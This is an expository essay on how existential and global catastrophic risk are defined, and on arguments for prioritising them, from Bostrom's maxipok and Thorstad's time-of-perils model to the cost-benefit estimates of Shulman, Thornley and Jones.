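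Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before the regime takes over, life under it is worth nothing, and humanity has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and regaining the full 100. The takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later removes the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys most of the remaining expected value, even though the loss is only a ninety-ninth the size of the first. If life under the regime were worth 5, removing the chance of escape would not count as an existential catastrophe, since expected value would fall only from about 6 to 5.

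The same approach uses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly increases expected value, such as the origin of life or an unlikely escape from the dictatorship.

Five years later, Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, again defined existential catastrophe in terms of potential, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". "Humanity" includes any beings that might succeed *Homo sapiens*. Ord names three outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated the collapse with survivors forced to live as foragers forever on a ruined planet, and the dystopia with "a world in chains" under a totalitarian regime.

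In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines all these definitions in detail, beginning with extinction. Humanity will eventually die out because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into another species, or leave the Earth and flourish elsewhere, and neither would be cause for alarm. The best definition Greaves finds is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It still leaves out the dictatorships, as well as climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

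Greaves then considers three meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future still possible. On this reading, the second dictatorship destroys no potential, because the 1 per cent chance of escape keeps the best future open. Even extinction might not destroy any, since physics allows an extremely improbable fluctuation that brings everyone back. The second is the value to expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. But many existential catastrophes, including permanent dictatorships, are frightening because humanity would not act well in them, and this reading excludes that possibility. The third meaning, expected value, avoids these problems. Greaves concludes that definitions by potential and by expected value are equivalent once "potential" has its best meaning, and would prefer people to say "expected value", but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

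The question of how much loss is enough then has a fairly exact form. Let *E* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*(C) its expected value if some event C happens, and *E*(X) its expected value if humanity died out painlessly today. C is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*(C) > α × (*E* − *E*(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Measuring the loss against painless extinction leaves out any value that has nothing to do with humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but finds 50 per cent reasonable too, and thinks a vague cut-off suits a vague concept.

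The phrase "if C happens" raises another problem. Suppose that a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and that the resistance finds out years later. The discovery makes the future look far worse, so a calculation with ordinary conditional probabilities would class it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery only revealed it. The calculation should therefore count only what C would cause, not what it would reveal. One way to do this is what philosophers call counterfactual imaging, which takes each possible world where C does not happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would have resulted if C had. If a world has no permanent dictatorship, adding the discovery does not create one, and the resistance there has merely found misleading evidence.

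A definition based on expected value has to state separately that the loss is permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction, yet the catastrophe would be over by 2200. Nobody in the field is worried about anything like this, so Greaves adds "permanent" and arrives at "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Permanence presumably has to be judged by what people could expect at the time. Otherwise, a dictatorship that fell against the odds would bring back the puzzle that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to use expected value.

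### How large a global catastrophe has to be

Definitions of global catastrophic risk rely less on philosophy and more on numbers than definitions of existential risk do. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković used the term for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They said that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic losses would qualify, but deliberately left the lower boundary vague. Sundaram and Mani call this the most widely used definition, though they consider the figures fairly arbitrary.

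A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the death of 10 per cent of the world's population. In a 2022 paper on worst-case climate change, Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to 25 per cent and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, both within years or decades. They wanted a category for catastrophes without historical precedent, and kept the 10 per cent level for a category they called "global decimation". With about 8.3 billion people alive, 10 per cent is 830 million and 25 per cent is about 2.1 billion, so Kemp's threshold is about two hundred times as high as one of 10 million deaths.

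Baum and Handoh's 2014 paper defines a global catastrophe, without a numerical threshold, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and pushes it into a significantly worse state. Sundaram and Mani find this more meaningful than a death toll, although they note that it doesn't address long-term effects. The definition explains why an event matters, since a society that absorbs heavy losses and carries on has not suffered the same kind of disaster as one that breaks down. Its drawback is that researchers can count deaths much more easily than they can tell whether a system has passed the limit of its resilience.

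### Five cases

The worldwide death toll of the Black Death is very uncertain. Sundaram and Mani write that it may have killed more than half of the global population. That looks like a mistake, because half is near the upper end of most estimates for Europe alone. Elsewhere, they report that the Black Death could fit Kemp and colleagues' 10 per cent category. A global figure of around a tenth is more plausible.

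Estimates for the two modern pandemics are more reliable. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts the deaths from the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population. COVID-19 killed 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 20 million in all, about 0.25 per cent of the world's population. The International Monetary Fund projected in 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy almost 14 trillion dollars by 2024.

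The other two cases are imaginary: a world dictatorship that never ends, and a stable society that lasts as long as humans can but never develops advanced technology. The table's first five rows cover definitions of existential catastrophe, and the last four cover definitions of global catastrophe. Bostrom classified most of these cases himself, but many of the other entries are judgements about how a definition applies.

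| Definition | Black Death | 1918 influenza | COVID-19 | Permanent world dictatorship | Stable future without advanced technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 2002 | No | No | No | Yes (crunch or shriek) | Yes (crunch) |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes (permanent stagnation) |
| Expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord; Greaves) | No | No | No | Yes, if life under it is bad enough | Depends on the value and odds of the alternatives |
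| Ord, 2020 | No | No | No | Yes (unrecoverable dystopia) | Yes for permanent foraging, otherwise disputable |
| Extinction or irreversible collapse (Sundaram and Mani) | No | No | No | No | Only if it follows a collapse |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the higher death toll or the economic cost | Yes, by the general wording | Only if people are much worse off |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2016 | Borderline | No | No | Only if 10% die | Only if 10% die |
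| Kemp and colleagues, 2022 | Probably not | No | No | Only if 25% die and critical systems fail | Only if 25% die and critical systems fail |
| Baum and Handoh, 2014 | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Only if the change is for the worse |

Unlike definitions of existential catastrophe, definitions of global catastrophe disagree about some events that have already happened. Both modern pandemics would count under Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, whereas Huggel and colleagues assume that neither does, because neither threatened humanity's survival. A claim that global catastrophes are rare, or that they happen about once a century, may therefore depend on the choice of threshold.

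The dictatorship also doesn't fit the usual view that existential risks are the worst subset of global catastrophic risks. Under a death threshold of 10 or 25 per cent, a regime that took power without mass killing and never lost it would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. Sundaram and Mani's definition of global catastrophic risk accepts an altered "future trajectory of humanity" as an alternative to deaths, which could include such a regime, but they reserve the term for disasters from which people can recover.

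### Whose good future?

According to an entry on the EA Forum, Ord's category of dystopia includes more than brutal dictatorships. Most people living in an "enforced" dystopia don't want it, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, but everyone stays trapped because no individual can safely stop cooperating. In a "desired" dystopia, most of the inhabitants are content. As an example of a stagnant world government, Bostrom described one that a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might set up. The movement's followers would say that they had fulfilled humanity's potential, so anyone who defines the outcome as a catastrophe has to assume that they are wrong.

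Even a comfortable future might count as a catastrophe under some moral theories. Most people would be delighted if everyone, for the rest of time, lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. The EA Forum entry notes that a classical utilitarian might have to call this a dystopia, since a world designed to produce as much happiness as possible would contain far more value. Conversely, people who care most about preventing suffering might see nothing terrible in a future of sophisticated machines that feel nothing, which Bostrom considers a catastrophe.

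The low-technology future divides people even more sharply, partly because some compare it with the best possible future and others with the expected value of the future. Suppose that developing advanced technology gives humanity a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise leads to extinction, worth 0. The expected value is 30. A safe, simple society worth 20 would lose 80 per cent of the best possible future but only a third of the expected value, so it would not be an existential catastrophe even if α were 50 per cent. If someone instead values the technological future at 10,000, by adding up the happiness of trillions of extra people, the expected value rises to 3,000 and the same simple society would lose more than 99 per cent of it.

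Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the simple society but disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, because one cares more about enormous future populations. They can also share the same values but disagree because one thinks technology is more dangerous. Bostrom's classes rule out both disputes by defining permanent failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed a related oddity in which, if the standard is the most optimistic future humanity could reach, merely failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. Using expected value avoids that result but requires both a theory of value and the odds of every alternative. Political critics of the field have since emphasized the assumptions behind "potential".

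### Speaking only of extinction and collapse

One way to avoid disputes about humanity's potential is to define the risks by specific outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" where that term is sufficient, because everyone understands it, while "existential risk" is jargon. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins confine their review as far as possible to "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" Sundaram and Mani, writing for a UN office, define existential risks as hazards that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. This approach suits scientists and officials, who can investigate whether a pathogen could kill everyone without first agreeing on the best possible future for humanity.

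Even the plainer terms involve some value judgments. Calling extinction premature implies that humanity ought to have lasted longer, and whether intelligent machines could count as successors depends on what made humans worth preserving. "Collapse" raises similar questions. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 definition includes disasters whose survivors could not rebuild society to current standards of living, which makes present-day prosperity the benchmark. Still, these disputes affect fewer cases than disputes about potential, and most people would recognise a collapse.

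The serious objection to the narrow definition is that it leaves out permanent disasters that people survive. A dictatorship that nobody can escape could ruin as many lives as a collapse, and people would have just as much reason to prevent it. Greaves adds that some people don't think extinction would be so terrible. On a person-affecting view, for example, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. It is unclear how bad the loss of future generations would be on that view. People with such views may still regard permanent tyranny as one of the worst things that could happen, but they couldn't express this in a vocabulary limited to extinction and collapse.

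In climate research, Huggel and colleagues define an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of a particular subject, which could be a person, a community, a nation or humanity. The threat can be to survival or to basic human needs, but a loss of well-being beyond those needs usually doesn't count. Sea-level rise is therefore existential for a small island state even if the rest of the world adapts. The definition fits common opinion fairly well, since it would include a dictatorship that starved its people but exclude a comfortable low-technology society. However, it is too broad to single out the disasters the field began with, those from which humanity as a whole could never recover.

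An author can answer the objection about dictatorships by defining existential catastrophe as "extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent worldwide tyranny". This includes the main case that the narrow definition misses, and readers don't have to accept anything about posthumanity or technological maturity. A stable society without advanced technology would still not count, and anyone who considers it a catastrophe would have to argue for that openly. That seems fair, since so many people would be happy to live in such a society.

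## The argument that preventing existential catastrophe should come first

Many people in the field hold that preventing existential catastrophe should take priority over almost every other way of helping humanity, including relieving poverty and disease. Their argument combines a comparison Derek Parfit made in 1984 with a calculation Bostrom published in 2013.

### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's calculation

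Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and the larger one would also kill the other 83 million. But the larger war would also prevent every later generation from existing. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

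The comparison assumes that the survivors of the smaller war eventually rebuild. If they never did, that war would also be an existential catastrophe on most definitions, and the gap between the two wars would shrink.

Parfit was right about what most people think at first. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley describe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

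In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many future lives an existential catastrophe could prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the future contains 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

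That is the cautious version. If people settle other star systems and future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. Suppose this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and someone lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Bostrom values that reduction at 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying the inputs gives 10³⁰. The conclusion is the same despite this ten-billion-fold error, which is a reason to be uneasy about reasoning with numbers this large.

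Bostrom drew from this a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is for people trying to benefit humanity impartially, and Bostrom accepts that they have other moral aims too. It differs from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction, so the worst case is always imminent extinction, and planning for that would favour simply enjoying the time left.

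The argument for maxipok needs four premises:

- Good lives in the future count as much as good lives now, and it is better if more of them exist.
- If humanity gets through the present dangers, it will probably last for an extremely long time.
- People should choose the action with the highest expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny.
- Nothing else that people can do now would improve the long-term future by a comparable amount.

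Ord's *The Precipice* adds reasons that don't depend on counting future lives. People alive today inherited knowledge, institutions and unfinished projects from earlier generations, and arguably owe it to those generations to pass them on. Ord also compares humanity to a young person who risks a whole life for a thrill, and thinks a civilisation, like a person, ought to have virtues such as prudence and patience. If there is no other intelligent life, human extinction would leave nobody to understand or appreciate the universe. Bostrom cites a related idea from the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves some loyalty.

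These reasons appeal to people who reject utilitarianism, but they don't establish that existential risk should come first. A duty to one's ancestors has to be weighed against duties to people who are hungry now, and the figure of 100 million lives doesn't measure how strong that duty is. Some philosophers don't accept that the timing of extinction matters much. James Lenman has argued that it matters little when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

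### Whether possible people count

On a person-affecting view, people who are never born lose nothing, because they never exist to be worse off. Extinction is then bad mainly because it kills everyone alive. Bostrom's calculation would use 8.3 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the same tiny reduction in risk would be worth 83 lives. Parfit's ranking would reverse, since the war that kills 99 per cent of people would do nearly as much harm as one that kills everyone.

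Parfit also made the best-known objection to such views. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they change who exists. If an outcome can be bad only when it is worse for someone, then a policy that leaves people in 2200 with a ruined climate wrongs none of them, provided their lives are worth living, because without the policy other people would have existed instead. Most people find this hard to believe. However, the objection supports only the claim that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Someone can accept that without accepting that it is good to create more of them, which is the claim the argument for maxipok depends on.

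Bostrom also replies that advanced technology might let people alive today live for an extraordinarily long time, so a great deal would be at stake even on a person-affecting view. That could be true, but it sets aside the ethical dispute and relies on such technology arriving within a few decades.

The other way to reduce the estimated value of the future is to discount it. Economists often give future benefits less weight partly because they come later, which they call pure time preference. At 1 per cent a year, a billion people living on the Earth forever are worth about as much as a billion people living for one century, so the 10¹⁶ lives count as 10⁹ and Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth 10 lives. Many philosophers think pure time preference is a mistake, because pain in the year 2500 will hurt as much as pain today. They are probably right, but they generally accept discounting for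 uncertainty. That includes discounting for the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy a benefit, which is a more serious problem for maxipok.

### Tiny probabilities

Bostrom's calculation implies that a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction is worth more than saving a million people for certain. With 10⁵² lives at stake, even a far smaller chance would be worth more. A person who reasons this way could end up giving a malaria programme's entire budget to anyone who claims that enough lives are at stake, as long as the claim has some chance of being true. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues.

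One solution is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes two problems with this. If total value has an upper limit, the value of helping someone today depends on how much good already exists, including in ancient Egypt and in distant galaxies. A limit on badness is also much less plausible than a limit on goodness, since ten times as many people in agony does seem about ten times as bad. But if only goodness is limited, even a tiny chance of a hellish future could make human survival undesirable on balance.

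Ignoring every probability below some threshold is also a problem, because a thousand researchers might each lower the risk by less than the threshold but together lower it appreciably.

The worry about fanaticism applies most strongly to the most extreme calculations, and much less to ordinary public spending on existential risk, because the field's estimates are far higher than one in 100 million. Ord's estimate is one in six for this century. If a large government programme could cut that by a tenth of a percentage point, supporting it would require no unusual attitude to small probabilities, since people install smoke alarms against smaller risks.

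### Thorstad's model

Bostrom reaches his figure of 10¹⁶ lives by assuming that humanity, if it survives now, will last another billion years. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed that the chance of extinction was 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent a century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years. The expected number of future lives would fall from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁰, and Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth 100 lives.

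David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, developed this point into a general objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He grants most of the argument for maxipok, including the premises that more good lives are better and that people should maximise expected value. He objects to combining two beliefs that many people in the field hold: that existential risk is high, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

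The basic model, which Ord had already used, makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*. Every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. And extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity collects *v* for each century it survives, and the chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. The expected value of the future is therefore

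*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, lowering it from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and everything after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Those two amounts add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

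*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 per cent, the cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth 5 centuries. If the risk is 1 per cent, the cut adds only 0.1 points, but surviving is worth 100 centuries. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. Removing all of this century's risk would gain one century's worth of value. That is an enormous amount of good, since a century contains billions of lives, but it is ten million times less than the value of the future in Bostrom's calculation.

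High risk looks even worse for the argument when equal absolute reductions are compared, because there is little point in surviving this century if the next century's dangers are likely to be fatal. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only half a year when it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad then tries to restore the large value by changing the assumptions. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the 10 per cent cut is worth half a century at a risk of 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, which might describe a civilisation expanding through space, the cut is worth 60.5 centuries. The gains are much larger when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, with value growing by the square,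 the same cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries. Lowering the risk in every future century also helps less than one might expect. At a risk of 20 per cent, a permanent 10 per cent cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

The most promising way to rescue the argument is the time of perils hypothesis, an idea that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, including this one, with risk *r* in each, and let the risk afterwards be *q*. A safe future is then worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, and removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains

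*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed *v*. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the gain, measured in multiples of the value of one century, from a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

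| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Bostrom's billion years are ten million centuries, so an expected future of that length requires a later risk of about one in ten million per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone at one in 10,000 per century, a thousand times higher. Humanity would therefore have to eliminate nearly all the risk from its own technology and most of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. If it did so after two dangerous centuries, the 10 per cent cut would be worth about 160,000 centuries.

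Sagan and Ord hope that risk will fall steeply because humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk so much, and he tests the idea on international unity. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, slightly more than the United States has, came to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That would be a big improvement, but far less than the hypothesis requires.

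The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more precise reason in 2020. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a rational society would spend a growing share of its resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but has two doubts. First, the model makes consumption the source of risk, whereas most people in the field worry about technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it. Second, the model assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, but countries will probably spend too little because each benefits from safety that others pay for.

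Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But these hazards account for very little of the risk in Ord's estimates, and a hostile superintelligence or a determined group with an engineered virus could probably reach Mars. Settlements around other stars would offer better protection, but they would come many centuries too late.

Bostrom's 2013 article gives further reasons for optimism: a civilisation that has already discovered nearly every possible technology would have few dangerous ones left to find, and it would have superintelligent advisers. Thorstad explicitly leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting a single entity in charge of managing existential risks. This omission is significant because people who expect such AI this century have a concrete reason to think the dangerous period will be short. But an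 AI that powerful could also cause an existential catastrophe itself or make a bad government permanent.

The argument for maxipok doesn't require certainty about the time of perils, though Thorstad's objections give good reasons not to take it for granted. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to the optimistic case, with two dangerous centuries and then a billion safe years, should still value the 10 per cent cut at about 1,600 centuries. The hypothesis would stop mattering only at a probability of around one in a million, and none of Thorstad's objections justifies a probability that low. The model is therefore compatible with the claim that reducing existential risk has enormous value, but nearly all of this value depends on one speculative forecast about the distant future. A high risk today does not by itself strengthen the case.

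### Surviving and flourishing

Even if the long-term future matters enormously, there may be other ways to improve it. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can with Ord, argues in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that improving the future humanity gets if it survives may matter about as much as survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly the probability of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives.

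Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and the future after survival will be 10 per cent as good as the best one humanity could achieve. These figures are close to MacAskill's views. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80 per cent. Even raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would achieve as much as removing the risk.

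The comparison depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. MacAskill thinks that a world of free, happy and peaceful people could still be far worse than the best possible future, in ways that people today can't imagine. Anyone who thinks that such a world would be nearly as good as the best possible future will conclude that survival matters more. The comparison also leaves out how easily people could make progress on either problem. MacAskill calls this the strongest objection, so he claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark".

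*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok. In its main example, a strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent worse by restricting freedom and diversity. Someone who followed maxipok would choose the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99 to 95 per cent of the value of a free civilisation.

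Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, as Bostrom has suggested they might be. Good civilisations might keep improving until they reached roughly the same ideal. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that different groups could divide up the resources of space, with some using them well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere in between. For this to count against Maxipok, small improvements would also have to last. The paper argues that they might, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, which could make this century's values and institutions permanent.

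Some of this disagreement is about labels. Bostrom already classes a future that permanently achieves only a small part of its potential as an existential catastrophe, so preventing it is part of maxipok. The disagreement is real for losses too small to meet his definition, such as the 5 per cent loss under the world government. If preventing such losses should also be a priority, protecting democratic institutions could deserve as much longtermist charitable money as preventing pandemics.

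### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think that governments should not base their policy on it. They argue that if losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, as longtermists hold, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for the slightest reduction in existential risk, and voters would never accept that. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments use the same cost-benefit analysis that they already apply to road safety and pollution.

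American agencies put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued each life saved at $11.8 million, with $7 million at the low end of its range.

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than most researchers use, and assume that the package would lower the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk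 of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value per life. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. But on the cautious assumptions, the package would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Nobody has measured the effect, and Shulman and Thornley admit that defending their figure properly would take more space than they have. Whether their figure is plausible also depends on the size of the risk. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade,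 so the package would have to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to achieve their figure. If the true risk were ten times lower, it would have to remove more than half.

Their argument about pandemics is more solid because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so that reduction would mean preventing only one in five.

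Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what the best level of spending would be for AI alone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the official value of life of around $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death should then be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year of GDP per person. In the model, society divides its income between consumption and safety before a single moment of danger. If *s* is the share it should spend on safety, then

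*s*/(1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (size of the risk) × (value of life).

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. With low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

Jones's main estimate is far higher. It assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. For the United States that is over $4 trillion a year, roughly a hundred times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. This estimate gives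 no weight to future generations. If society cared about one future generation the size of the present one, the share would rise to 29.5 per cent.

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Under Jones's main assumptions, the best share falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The results give a strong reason to find out how large the risk is and what reduces it, but a much weaker reason to commit any particular sum. Economists can observe what people pay for safer cars, but they have no comparable evidence on how much safety a dollar of AI research buys.

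These calculations support much of what the field asks governments to do. A politician who cares only about living voters has good reason to spend more on preventing pandemics, and probably on AI safety and avoiding nuclear war. But the calculations don't establish that existential risk should come before everything else, because any other programme with a similar ratio of benefits to costs would have an equal claim on public money. They also reorder the field's priorities. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe, so preventing nuclear war ranks higher for someone counting present lives than for a longtermist. A permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would not appear in a calculation based on the risk of death.

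Shulman and Thornley argue that the practical difference is small, because the cheapest measures would remove most of the avoidable risk. Suppose safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve a 1 per cent risk from engineered pathogens. The first to be adopted would remove half a percentage point, and the second only a quarter of a point. Their argument is plausible for pandemics, where the good measures are fairly well known, but more doubtful for AI, because nobody knows whether the measures that would work are cheap.

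The difference remains large for refuges, shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. They would save very few of the people alive today, but they might determine whether humanity recovered or went extinct after a war that killed 99 per cent of people. Parfit thought the gap between those two outcomes mattered most, while a standard cost-benefit analysis counts it as the last 1 per cent of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend on refuges only as much as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

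## Where the probability estimates come from

Cost-benefit arguments for reducing existential risk need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. No existential catastrophe has happened, so the estimate can't come from counting past cases. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 published claims and the methods behind them. Some methods extrapolate from smaller disasters, and others model a chain of events that could end in catastrophe. About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI.

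A frequentist probability is the rate at which something happens over many repetitions, like the share of centuries in which a large asteroid hits the Earth. A Bayesian probability is a person's degree of belief, which should change as evidence comes in. A 1 in 10 chance that AI destroys humanity's potential this century has to be Bayesian, because there is only one such century to observe.

### What 200,000 years of survival show

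Researchers can estimate an upper limit on natural extinction risk without listing every hazard. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a constant annual extinction risk *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*μt*). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, *μt* is about 14, and the chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is about one in ten. Human survival is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as the first rate, but much weaker evidence against the second. The method also covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet, since humans have survived those too.

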